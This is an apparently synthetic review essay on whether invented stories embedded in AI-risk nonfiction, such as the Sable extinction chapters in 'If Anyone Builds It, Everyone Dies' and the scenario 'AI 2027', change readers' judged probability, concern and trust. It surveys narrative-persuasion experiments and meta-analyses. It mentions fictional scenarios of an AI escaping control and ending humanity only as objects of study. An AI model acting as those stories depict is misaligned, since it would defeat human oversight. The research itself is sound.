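# Does dramatized fiction inside nonfiction change how audiences judge AI risk claims?

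## How fiction is mixed into nonfiction about AI risk

Writers and filmmakers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often place an invented story inside a factual argument. The dangers they describe range from cheap killer drones to human extinction. Nobody has lived through the worst of these, so an invented story can stand in for the missing interviews with survivors and footage. Does the story make audiences find the surrounding argument more believable or less, and do people who already doubted the argument respond differently from everyone else? Most of the strong evidence comes from research on other subjects, such as climate change, and applies only partly to AI.

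In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans, people will lose control of it and humanity will die out. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the first part of the book contains the argument and the last part contains the case for stopping in time. The middle part is an invented story in which an AI named Sable brings about the end of humanity (chapters seven to nine, according to Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*).

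The authors write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction" and that even a few choices, each plausible by itself, make any one path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the site, they explain that some people find the danger more real once they have imagined one particular road to ruin. They add that their case rests on the arguments in the first part, not on the details of the story.

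The story is officially meant to affect readers' feelings, not their estimate of the odds. Readers who treat it that way will finish the middle chapters more alarmed but no more or less convinced than before. But some may take the vivid account of events as evidence that the ending is likely. Others may find a detail absurd and count it against the argument, even though the argument never depended on it.

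### Four ways of mixing

The Sable chapters are a case of embedded fiction, an invented story or acted scene inside a work that its makers otherwise present as fact. They are one of the clearest cases because the scenario has clear borders and a fiction label. A fiction label is any notice, such as a subtitle or caption, from which the audience can learn that a story is invented. Here the heading "One Extinction Scenario" largely serves as that label.

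The AI Futures Project wrote its April 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story about an invented company called OpenBrain, with two alternative endings. The forecast's stated goal is predictive accuracy. Documentary makers cut acted scenes in between interviews, as *The Social Dilemma* (2020) does with a fictional family.

A film can also be almost entirely fictional and still carry a factual message. In November 2017, a coalition of AI researchers and campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a short film set in a near future full of cheap autonomous weapons. The AI researcher Stuart Russell presented it at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). He also appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists. The climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) also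 uses fiction to carry a factual message, but without an expert appearing to support it.

These forms overlap. A docudrama portrays real events or issues with actors and written scenes, sometimes mixed with interviews, so it can resemble almost any of them. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, which Zacharek (2026) reviewed in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, has Andrew Garfield playing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Because the person and the company are real, viewers have to work out in each scene what happened and what a screenwriter made up. Stories also move from one form to another. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours filmed its own retelling of the Sable story and listed its factual references on a separate web page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, which viewers may not visit.

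For a researcher measuring the effect of the fiction, the forms differ mainly in how easily it can be removed. An editor could remove the fiction from Yudkowsky and Soares's book by cutting three chapters, and the rest would still be a book. Without its fiction, *Slaughterbots* would consist only of Russell's closing words. *AI 2027* is harder still because the story and the forecast are the same text, so a researcher would have to rewrite the forecast as a plain report. A plainer version may once have existed, since the forecasters credit the blogger Scott Alexander on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page with having rewritten their content "in an engaging style".

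### Four outcomes that people run together

"Believable" covers at least four separate judgements, and people often cite a study of one as if it were a study of another.

- Judged probability is how likely a person thinks the event is. Together with how serious the person thinks it would be, it makes up risk perception.
- Concern is how much the danger worries the person, which a researcher has to ask about separately.
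- Support for policy is what the person would have governments do: sign a treaty, say, or halt the largest AI projects.
- Credibility is how trustworthy and competent the person judges a source or a work to be.

Support for making AI risk a priority doesn't show how likely a person thinks disaster is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave about the book at Harvard. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or some similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if the companies building it went largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 57 percent of the 89 people in the main analysis put the probability at 40 percent or higher, while 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So at least a third of them thought the disaster was less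 likely than 40 percent but still wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority. Those views are consistent, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be reason enough to act.

Readers can also take AI risk seriously without finding a book's case for it credible. Collier writes as someone seriously worried about superintelligent AI, but judges the book's arguments unsound.

A single work can therefore raise one outcome and lower another. After reading an extinction story, someone may worry more, hold the same odds as before, and think less of the authors for using a thriller to make their point. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the story worked, depending on whether they measured only worry or only trust, even if both measurements were accurate.

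### The comparison that would answer the question

The most direct test is to give some people the nonfiction with the story and others the same nonfiction without it. The second group, called the control group, does everything the first group does except read the story. A coin toss or computer assigns people to the groups at random. Without random assignment, the result would be nearly worthless, because people who choose to read a story about the end of the world probably differ from people who skip it in how anxious they are, what they already believe about AI, and ways nobody has thought to ask about. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across the two groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to the story.

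The version with the story is three chapters longer, so its readers spend more time thinking about AI, and that alone might change their views. A careful experimenter would add a third group, whose version has three chapters of plain argument in place of the story.

Suppose 800 people take part in a study, 400 with the story and 400 without, and each then rates the probability of an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100. The control group averages 30 and the story group 34. Whether 4 points is a large difference depends on how much people's answers vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD). When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. If the SD is 20 points, the story's effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD, which researchers commonly call small. An effect of that size would put about 58 percent of the story group above the control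 group's average, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect. Dividing by the SD also lets researchers compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used five tick boxes.

The estimate is still imprecise because of chance. With 400 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 1 to 7 points.

An average rise of 4 points can also include a group whose scores fell. Suppose a fifth of the participants are sceptics, meaning people who doubted the claim or distrusted its source before they saw the message. If the story moves them down by 8 points and everyone else up by 7, the average still rises by 4. Only a separate analysis of the sceptics would reveal their fall, and it requires a large sample, because with 80 sceptics in each group the interval around their result extends about 6 points either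 way. Researchers also have to identify the sceptics before anyone starts reading. Otherwise, if the story puts some readers off and makes them sceptical, researchers can't distinguish them from people who were sceptical beforehand.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which the effects differed widely between outcomes. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each, one group used an AI writing tool to write a story about their own lives after the event. One control group read a ready-made story on the same issue, and another used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

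Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer to participants' own lives than the ready-made story did, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. The effect on policy attitudes varied more, from 0.16 SD in the first experiment to 0.54 SD in the second. Part of that difference may come from the questions, because the researchers replaced two attitude items with seven more finely graded ones between the experiments.

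The size of the effect also depended on the control group. The effect on closeness more than doubled, to 0.80 and 0.90 SD, when the comparison was with unrelated writing, because participants in that control group had encountered no story about the issue. The experiments are only a loose guide for AI risk, since the participants' stories stood alone, with no surrounding factual argument whose credibility could rise or fall.

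### Why a before-and-after survey cannot replace it

Questioning one audience twice is far cheaper. Kestin and Soares did this at the Harvard event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes in which Kestin also raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if increases and decreases were equally common.

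That is good evidence that the answers changed, but it doesn't show why. Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, warn medical teachers about this design. In their example, a hospital tests its trainee doctors before and after a year-long course in improving the quality of care. The scores may rise because of the course, or because the hospital ran its own quality campaign in the same year, and statistical significance can't show which.

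Outside events are unlikely to explain the change in answers at Harvard, because the audience was in the lecture hall for only an hour. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel pressure to report one, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the results would overstate the event's effect. A control group that sat through a similar event would have felt similar pressures, so comparing the two groups would have largely cancelled them out.

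Everyone at Harvard attended the same event, so even if it caused the whole rise, the survey could not separate the effect of any embedded fiction from the effects of the argument and the speaker.

It is also little help with sceptics, because the median estimate before the talk was already in the 40 to 60 percent range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Kestin and Soares found that newcomers and experts reacted differently: of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This split concerns what people knew beforehand rather than how much risk they already saw, since familiar and unfamiliar attendees came in with similar estimates. Ten experts is also a very small sample.

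A larger audience would not have solved this, because before-and-after surveys are least reliable for sceptics. Suppose a researcher picks out everyone who answered "under 5 percent" the first time. Some of them firmly believe it. Others were in a carefree mood or answered in a hurry, and would usually have said 10 percent. When surveyed again, this second group will tend to give higher answers, whatever they have watched or read since. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a film seem to have persuaded sceptics when it changed nobody's mind. In a randomised experiment, the control group's sceptics also give higher answers the second time, so the researcher can subtract their increase from that of the sceptics who saw the film.

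## How stories change beliefs, and how large the average effect is

Psychologists who study persuasion mostly expect a story to help its author's case, because people who are caught up in a plot rarely argue with it. But their research also suggests several ways a story can have no effect or backfire, and their theories disagree most about how sceptics will respond.

### How a story could raise belief

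Much later research starts from Green and Brock's (2000) account in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They use the term narrative transportation for absorption in a story, in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on its events. In the metaphor, which comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, a reader travels into the world of the story, loses touch with parts of the world left behind, and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock's theory later became known as the transportation-imagery model.

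In this model, absorption changes beliefs in several ways. Absorbed readers less easily think of facts that contradict the story, and they are reluctant to look for them because that would interrupt the story. This matters if, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed, people believe what they read by default and need effort to reject it. The imagery also makes the events feel a little like first-hand experience, which can shape attitudes powerfully. Finally, readers grow attached to the characters and then give more weight to what those characters believe and go through.

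None of this requires elaboration, psychologists' term for thinking a message through and comparing it with what one already knows. The first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book encourages elaboration, while the Sable chapters are more likely to transport readers.

In 2002 Michael Slater and Donna Rouner adapted an older theory of elaboration to entertainment that carries a deliberate message, such as a soap opera about safe sex. In their extended elaboration likelihood model, absorption in the plot and identification with a character, or seeing events through that character's eyes, reduce counterarguing, which means producing objections to a message while taking it in. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, suggest that in this model the story may only make the audience less resistant, while the message inside it persuades them. If so, an absorbing story with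 a weak argument would persuade few people.

Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 account covers how stories may reduce resistance to persuasion. Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain her reasoning in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. People who feel pushed towards a view tend to resist it, a response called reactance, but viewers absorbed in a story may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. Viewers who feel connected to a character may also trust that character enough to accept an unwelcome message without arguing.

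Dramas may also attract viewers who would have avoided the same message if it were stated more openly, as Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) point out in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. That could matter a good deal for a film about AI, but it matters less for three chapters in the middle of a book, which hardly anyone reaches without having already chosen to read the argument.

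### How a story could lower belief

Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic, whose model Nera and colleagues summarise, hold that audiences stop being absorbed in a story when its plot contradicts itself or doesn't fit how the world works, but not necessarily because the story is invented. According to Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, readers whose own experience contradicts a story may switch to reading it critically and start raising the objections that absorption was supposed to prevent.

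In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 students read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion. Students who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. But either could cause the other, since absorbed readers may overlook a story's flaws.

Audiences can also notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and reactance may then push their beliefs away from the message, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Fiction embedded in nonfiction can hardly hide its intent to persuade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its conclusion in its title and argues for it for six chapters before readers meet Sable. The story therefore can't persuade by concealing its motive, although absorption could still work in other ways.

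Or readers may enjoy the story but not apply it to the real world. Green and Brock cite evidence from 1985 that people store facts they met in a story separately from what they know about the real world. However, they also cite a 1991 experiment in which readers seemed to accept even false statements from a story, such as "mental illness is contagious". Treating a story as only fiction would, by itself, reduce its effect to zero without making anyone more doubtful. But a reader who decides that the middle of a nonfiction book is science fiction may start to see the rest of the book that way too.

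These theories agree that people absorbed in a story object less, but they differ on how stories affect people who already have objections. If stories work by suppressing counterarguments, they should persuade sceptics most, because people who already agree have few counterarguments to suppress. If stories work only while they seem realistic, they should persuade sceptics least, because someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd will also find a story about one absurd and look for mistakes in it.

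Researchers also disagree about how much argument quality matters. In Green and Brock's theory, it plays a minor role because absorbed readers have little attention left to judge the argument. But Nera and colleagues cite a study by Constanze Schreiner and others in which stories with strong arguments persuaded people more than stories with weak ones, especially people who initially doubted the point.

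### "Murder at the Mall"

Green and Brock first tested their theory on students at Ohio State University, using a true story. They adapted nine pages from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl named Katie to death at a shopping mall. Nuland was describing what happens to a dying body. He did not argue that malls are dangerous or that hospitals should lock such patients in, so any readers who came away believing these things had drawn the conclusion themselves.

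Ninety-seven students took part in the first experiment, 69 in the second and 274 in the third. After reading, they estimated how often people are stabbed to death in the United States and in Ohio malls. They also said how much freedom psychiatric patients should have and whether the world is just. Green and Brock measured transportation by asking the students to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale, and then divided each sample at the median into more and less transported readers.

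The more transported readers thought stabbings were more common than the less transported readers did. In the first experiment, they averaged 11.4 on an index of two eight-option questions, while the less transported readers averaged 10.3. Across the three experiments, the gap was between 0.3 and 0.4 SD. The gap in beliefs about psychiatric patients was about 0.4 SD in the first experiment but less than 0.2 SD in the other two. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

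In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked the students to go back and circle every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more transported readers circled about four on average, and the less transported readers circled more than ten. This difference is equally consistent with absorption suppressing objections and with false notes making students less absorbed, which is what the theories about realism predict.

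All three experiments share this ambiguity because Green and Brock grouped readers by how they responded to the story, rather than assigning them to be transported or not. Whatever made readers respond that way may also explain their answers about stabbings. For example, someone who already worries about violent crime might find a murder in a mall more gripping.

Green and Brock tested that possibility with another 50 students, asking their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story. These opinions did not predict how transported the students became, and the more transported students changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. So the results probably don't come from people being absorbed by what they already believed. But some people may simply go along with whatever they read, which would give them both high transportation scores and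 large changes of opinion. The scale makes this harder to rule out, because readers who agree with one of its 15 statements, "The events in the narrative have changed my life," are already reporting that the story influenced them.

The obvious remedy is to change how absorbed people are and see whether their beliefs change too. In their second experiment, Green and Brock told some students to imagine themselves as Katie's older sister and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). Neither instruction reliably changed transportation. Several students in the second group said they got caught up in the story and forgot to look for hard words.

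A fourth experiment, which used a milder story, worked better. In the story, a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an iceberg, and neither can bring himself to eat the other. Students who had to look for hard words scored 59 for transportation, and those who read normally scored 64. The normal readers also agreed more with the beliefs about loyalty and friendship that the story implied. They averaged 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.65 for those looking for hard words, a difference of about 0.3 SD. People who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

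This is better evidence that absorption causes belief, because the instructions came from the experimenters. But besides reducing absorption, looking for hard words slightly reduced how much of the story students remembered. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted for how many elements of the story the students mentioned in listing their thoughts. The comparison with people who had not read the story is less controlled, because most of those people answered the questions at the end of a different study.

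All these beliefs were about things people already know happen, such as murder and loyalty between friends, so the stories could at most make them seem more common or more important. A story about superintelligent AI has to persuade many readers that what it describes is possible at all.

### The average effect across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The averages from several meta-analyses of stories measure different effects because they compare stories with different things.

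*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) covers 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. It examines what produces transportation, or absorption in a story, and what follows from it. Comparing more absorbed people with less absorbed ones doesn't measure the effect of having a story rather than none. Pooling such comparisons doesn't establish causation either, because the correlations can all share the same weakness.

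According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, a 2016 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found that stories, compared with control conditions, moved beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction of their message. Rahmani and colleagues have since repeated that comparison with nearly three times as many people, using only randomized experiments with film, television, radio and podcasts. Across 63 comparisons of a story with either nothing or something unrelated, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations.

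The average effect on beliefs alone was 0.32 SD. In the imaginary study of AI risk described earlier, that would be a rise of about 6 points on the 100-point scale.

The effect may be smaller in practice. The average was 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments but 0.11 in field experiments, and the interval around the field result included zero. Rahmani and colleagues also probably raised the average a little by counting an effect as positive, whichever way it went, when the original researchers had made no clear prediction and the theory was ambiguous. A story that backfired in such a study would have been counted as persuasive.

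A story usually has to be more persuasive than a plain message with the same content, which is a harder test than being more persuasive than no message. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of stories with such plain messages. Oschatz and Marker, whose meta-analysis also includes printed stories, found 14 studies that measured the effects of a single message both immediately and later.

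| Meta-analysis | Story compared with | Average over all outcomes, in SD (95% interval) | Average for beliefs, in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Nothing, or an unrelated message | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A plain message with the same content | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | A plain message | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
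| Oschatz and Marker, later | A plain message | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |

In both meta-analyses, the estimated advantage of a story over a plain message in changing beliefs is close to zero when people answer soon afterwards. Oschatz and Marker's interval is narrow enough to make a large immediate advantage unlikely, but Rahmani and colleagues' is too wide to rule out much. Oschatz and Marker did find that stories had an advantage in changing attitudes (0.17 SD) and intentions (0.16 SD). So a story may do more than a plain message to change how people feel about a subject, or what they plan to do, without doing more to change what they think is true.

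Beliefs and behaviour are only loosely connected. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between them, so differences in belief account for about 3 percent of the variation in behaviour. An average effect that combines beliefs with intentions and behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether readers now find a claim more believable.

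Other reviews are somewhat more favorable to stories. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories had an advantage overall, though the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, pooled studies of environmental messages and found that stories raised risk perception, particularly in video. Environmental risk is closer to the subject of AI than the topics of most of this research. But a story could easily raise risk perception by making a danger seem more serious without making it seem more likely.

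The effects also vary a good deal from study to study. Oschatz and Marker estimate that close to two thirds of the variation in their immediate results reflects real differences between studies and measures, and the rest is due to chance. Printed stories had an average advantage of 0.23 SD over plain messages and audiovisual stories had one of 0.08 SD, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the seven studies that used fiction, the immediate advantage was 0.07 SD, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.18.

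They also tested whether transportation explains why stories persuade better, and found that it explains very little. People were more absorbed in the stories than in the plain messages, and absorbed people were slightly more persuaded, but this contributed only 0.01 to the stories' advantage, compared with 0.13 from everything else. The estimate comes from only seven studies and has little statistical power, so transportation may well matter more. If the figure is even roughly right, though, most of the advantage comes from something else.

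Whatever advantage stories have over plain messages seems to last. In Oschatz and Marker's follow-ups, one day to six months after the message, the gap between the two was about as large as at the start. Persuasion may still have faded, because the gap would also stay the same if both effects shrank at the same rate. Rahmani and colleagues found similar average effects in studies that measured them immediately (0.27 SD) and studies that waited longer than a day (0.20 SD), but these were mostly different studies with different stories. Almost all the studies that tested people both soon after the story and much later found that the effect had shrunk.

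These averages suggest that adding a story to a book like Yudkowsky and Soares's may well raise belief, but that three more chapters of argument might raise it just as much if people read them. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories is attracting an audience, but their experiments could not test this because participants didn't choose what to watch.

Even this cautious reading goes beyond the evidence. More than half of the papers that Rahmani and colleagues collected are about health or prejudice against groups. The researchers also left out experiments that combined a story with a plain message if the story's effect couldn't be isolated. Fiction embedded in nonfiction is that kind of combination, so their averages describe stories that stand alone and can't show whether a story makes the argument around it look better or worse.

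### An episode of *The X-Files*

That meta-analysis includes two experiments by Nera and colleagues in which a story failed to persuade. The researchers tested whether conspiracy fiction makes people believe in real conspiracies, using "My Struggle", a 2016 episode of the television series *The X-Files*. In the episode, the investigators Fox Mulder and Dana Scully discover that a worldwide elite is using alien technology to take over the United States.

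In the first experiment, 78 participants in Belgium watched the 44-minute episode online. Thirty-seven answered questions about conspiracies after watching, and the other 41, the control group, answered them before. The questions were about real life. For instance, participants rated how far they agreed that Western governments are willing to commit illegal acts, including assassinations, to protect secrets.

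Nera and colleagues expected the episode to increase agreement, but people who had already watched it agreed slightly less than the control group, averaging 4.35 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.83. The difference is about 0.4 SD, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

They therefore ran the experiment again, this time registering in advance their prediction of a boomerang effect. The 166 British participants read a summary of the episode and watched its last eight minutes. The two groups gave practically the same answers, so there was neither a boomerang effect nor persuasion.

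A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, Nera and colleagues combined the two experiments in a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 4.5 times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it had an effect in either direction. They were 20 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had a positive effect, which is strong evidence by the usual conventions.

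The figure of 20 deserves some caution because it partly reflects the first experiment, in which the difference happened to be opposite to the expected direction. Nera and colleagues also planned the second experiment to detect an effect of 0.4 SD, well above the average of 0.24 that Rahmani and colleagues later found for stories in general. With 166 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD. The experiments make it unlikely that the episode was as persuasive as a good laboratory story, but they could have missed a small effect.

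Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that Nera and colleagues did not measure participants' prior beliefs. The control group in the first experiment may have been more inclined to believe in conspiracies from the start, which would have hidden a persuasive effect. The criticism is fair because each group had only about 40 people, even though Nera and colleagues assigned them by the last digit of their phone numbers. It is weaker against the second experiment, which was twice as large and in which they adjusted for participants' general tendency to believe in conspiracies. Adornetti recommends questioning everyone twice and giving the control group an unrelated story. That would be more precise, though the first round of questions might reveal the experiment's purpose.

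Participants in the second experiment rated their attention at 5.8 out of 7 and their enjoyment at 4.8, so boredom doesn't explain the result. But their prior views affected how they responded to the story. Those with a stronger general belief in conspiracies found the episode more plausible (a correlation of 0.57), produced fewer counterarguments (−0.38) and enjoyed it more. In the first experiment, people who believed less in conspiracies were also more likely to identify with Scully, the sceptic of the pair. Identification is supposed to help a story persuade people who would otherwise resist its message, but here the doubters could identify with a character who shared their doubts.

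These correlations can't establish that disbelief caused the counterarguing, but they fit the theories about realism better than the idea that stories persuade sceptics without provoking resistance.

### Are extraordinary claims the exception?

Nera and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure, each with different consequences for stories about human extinction. One is that conspiracy theories are widely ridiculed, and putting one into a television drama may have made it look even sillier. In other experiments, people who read plain material supporting a conspiracy theory came to believe the theory more.

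If ridicule is the problem, the effect of an extinction story will depend on what the people around its readers think of the idea. Among people who consider AI extinction a joke, a thriller about it could confirm that impression. But AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk is 5 percent, take it more seriously than most people take alien conspiracies.

Another explanation is that the plot was too far-fetched to count as evidence. Nera and colleagues contrast the episode with Oliver Stone's film *JFK* (1991), about the assassination of President Kennedy. An earlier study had found that *JFK* did affect viewers' beliefs about a conspiracy. The film contains nothing supernatural, and Stone presented it as the result of serious investigation. The comparison is rough because the two works differ in almost every respect, but it suggests that a story can make a bold claim more convincing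 if the story looks like a report of something real.

The *X-Files* experiments found that an outlandish plot didn't strengthen fairly ordinary suspicions. Participants were asked whether governments break the law to keep secrets and whether secret military technology exists, rather than whether aliens were involved in a takeover of the United States. Average agreement was already above the midpoint of the scale. The experiments therefore don't show whether a sober, detailed plot can strengthen an extraordinary claim, which is the question that matters for the Sable chapters and *AI 2027*.

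The missing evidence may be the most useful explanation for authors. Mulder's theory rests on events that viewers know are invented, so the episode gave them no reason to believe it. Schreiner's finding about strong arguments suggests that doubters in particular need such reasons. Embedded fiction should then have an advantage over a television episode, because the surrounding chapters supply reasons. But this would help only readers who found those chapters convincing, or at least worth considering. Other readers would have little more reason to accept the Sable scenario than viewers had to accept Mulder's theory.

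One experiment comes closer to the problem of AI risk because it concerned a catastrophe that experts took seriously and few living people had experienced. In 2018, before COVID-19, Mesfin Bekalu and colleagues published an experiment on messages about pandemic influenza. According to the appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, they showed 627 people either clips from the disaster film *Contagion* or a plain informational message. Rahmani and colleagues cite the result as a case in which the story was less informative and less persuasive than the plain message. *Contagion* contains nothing supernatural for viewers to reject, so evidently even a realistic story about a danger that experts accept can persuade less than a plain message.

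## Experiments that label the same story fact or fiction

A report that an AI had escaped its makers' control would be strong evidence that this can happen if the report were true, and no evidence if it were invented. If readers reasoned this way, labeling a story as fiction would stop it from changing what they believe. A writer could then label an AI scenario as invented and trust readers to judge the argument separately from the story.

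To test whether labeling a story fact or fiction changes how much it persuades, psychologists give people the same text and tell some, chosen at random, that the events happened and the rest that a writer made them up. Careful researchers also give a third group an unrelated story. Without that group, finding the same average beliefs under both labels could mean either that the story persuaded people under both or that it persuaded nobody.

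### A murder in a newspaper, a magazine and a dream

Green and Brock varied the label in all four of their experiments on absorption. In the first, some students read the story "Murder at the Mall" in narrow columns, with a note that an Ohio daily newspaper had reported the events. The others read it in the format of a literary magazine, with a notice that any resemblance to real people was "of course coincidental". The third experiment added a label that presented the murder as a doctor's dream, published in the proceedings of a conference on dreams.

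The labels did not reliably change how absorbed the students became or what they believed about stabbings, psychiatric patients and justice. But in each of these three experiments, about a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, even though the label was at the top of every page in the second and third. The most common mistake was to call the story true when it was labelled fiction. Green and Brock suggest that the vivid details made the story feel like the memory of a real event, or that some students thought the question asked for their own opinion, which would have been correct because Nuland's story is true.

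A label that so many readers forget or reject can't have much effect, so Green and Brock also analyzed the students who remembered it separately. The results were mixed. In the first experiment, students who read the story as fiction thought violence was more common than students who read it as news did. In the second, the news readers wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, by about 11 points on a 120-point index, or roughly half a standard deviation. The third experiment showed a similar gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

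Leaving out the students who forgot the label also undoes the random assignment. Readers who found the story most lifelike may have been the most likely to forget that it was fiction and the most likely to change their beliefs. If so, leaving them out would make the fiction label seem to weaken the story's effect more than it did.

The fourth experiment handled the problem better. Before reading about the boy and the dog on the iceberg, students had to circle whether the story was fiction or a historical account, and then they saw the correct answer. Of the 165 students who received a label, only 11 later got it wrong. The label still had no detectable effect on absorption or beliefs, so readers apparently can be influenced by a story they know is invented. However, the beliefs were about loyalty and friendship, which people can learn about as well from a fable as from a true story.

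Strange and Leung (1999), in *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments*, used a more political subject. Some of their 95 participants read no story, and the rest read about a teenager planning to drop out of high school. One version emphasised problems at his inner-city school, and the other his emotional and motivational problems. Whether presented as news or as fiction, the account influenced what participants saw as the causes of the dropout problem across the United States, and how urgently they thought policymakers should attend to education and health care reform. If participants were split evenly among the no-story group and the four combinations of version and label, each group had only 19 people, so the study is better evidence that fiction can influence such judgements than that it influences them as much as news does.

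### Honest invention and exposed lies

A fiction label does not accuse the author of anything. Novelists may invent events, and readers know that a novel can still be accurate about cities, illnesses or how people behave. It is different if the author claimed that the events were true and was then found out. Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, call this a fake story. (Paratext is the information that accompanies a text, such as a preface or the word "novel" on a cover.)

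They first asked 135 students what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a fake one. The students expected a news source to be the most trustworthy and a fake one the least, with fiction in between. They also expected fiction to be the most absorbing.

In a separate experiment, 186 members of a British online panel read either a shortened "Murder at the Mall" under one of three labels or an unrelated story from the same book. Readers of the fake version learned from its label that the author had claimed the story was true, but that this turned out to be a lie, which he later admitted. Participants then rated statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are. The table combines the students' expectations with the experiment's results.

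| Label | Expected trust in the source (1 to 5) | Absorption while reading (1 to 7) | Belief that patients are dangerous (1 to 7) | Difference in belief from the unrelated story, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News or nonfiction | 4.15 | 4.41 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.28 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.46 | 0.59 |
| None (unrelated story) | not asked | 4.06 | 3.90 | – |

The story changed beliefs under every label, even when labeled a lie. Labeling it a lie reduced the change by about half a standard deviation compared with labeling it honest fiction. The effects of the fiction and nonfiction labels did not differ reliably, despite the large gap in expected trust. People can apparently regard fiction as less trustworthy and still learn as much from it as from nonfiction.

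Readers who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were less persuaded when the story was labeled fake than when it was labeled nonfiction. Among low scorers, the story was about equally persuasive under either label. This matters for books about AI risk, which probably attract readers who enjoy effortful thinking.

Appel and Maleckar attribute the gap between the fiction and fake labels to absorption, because readers who expected a lie were less absorbed, and less absorbed readers changed their minds less. This explanation is plausible, but they measured absorption without manipulating it, so it is open to the same doubts as Green and Brock's early experiments. They also used only one story, which was unusually gripping.

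### When labels did make a difference

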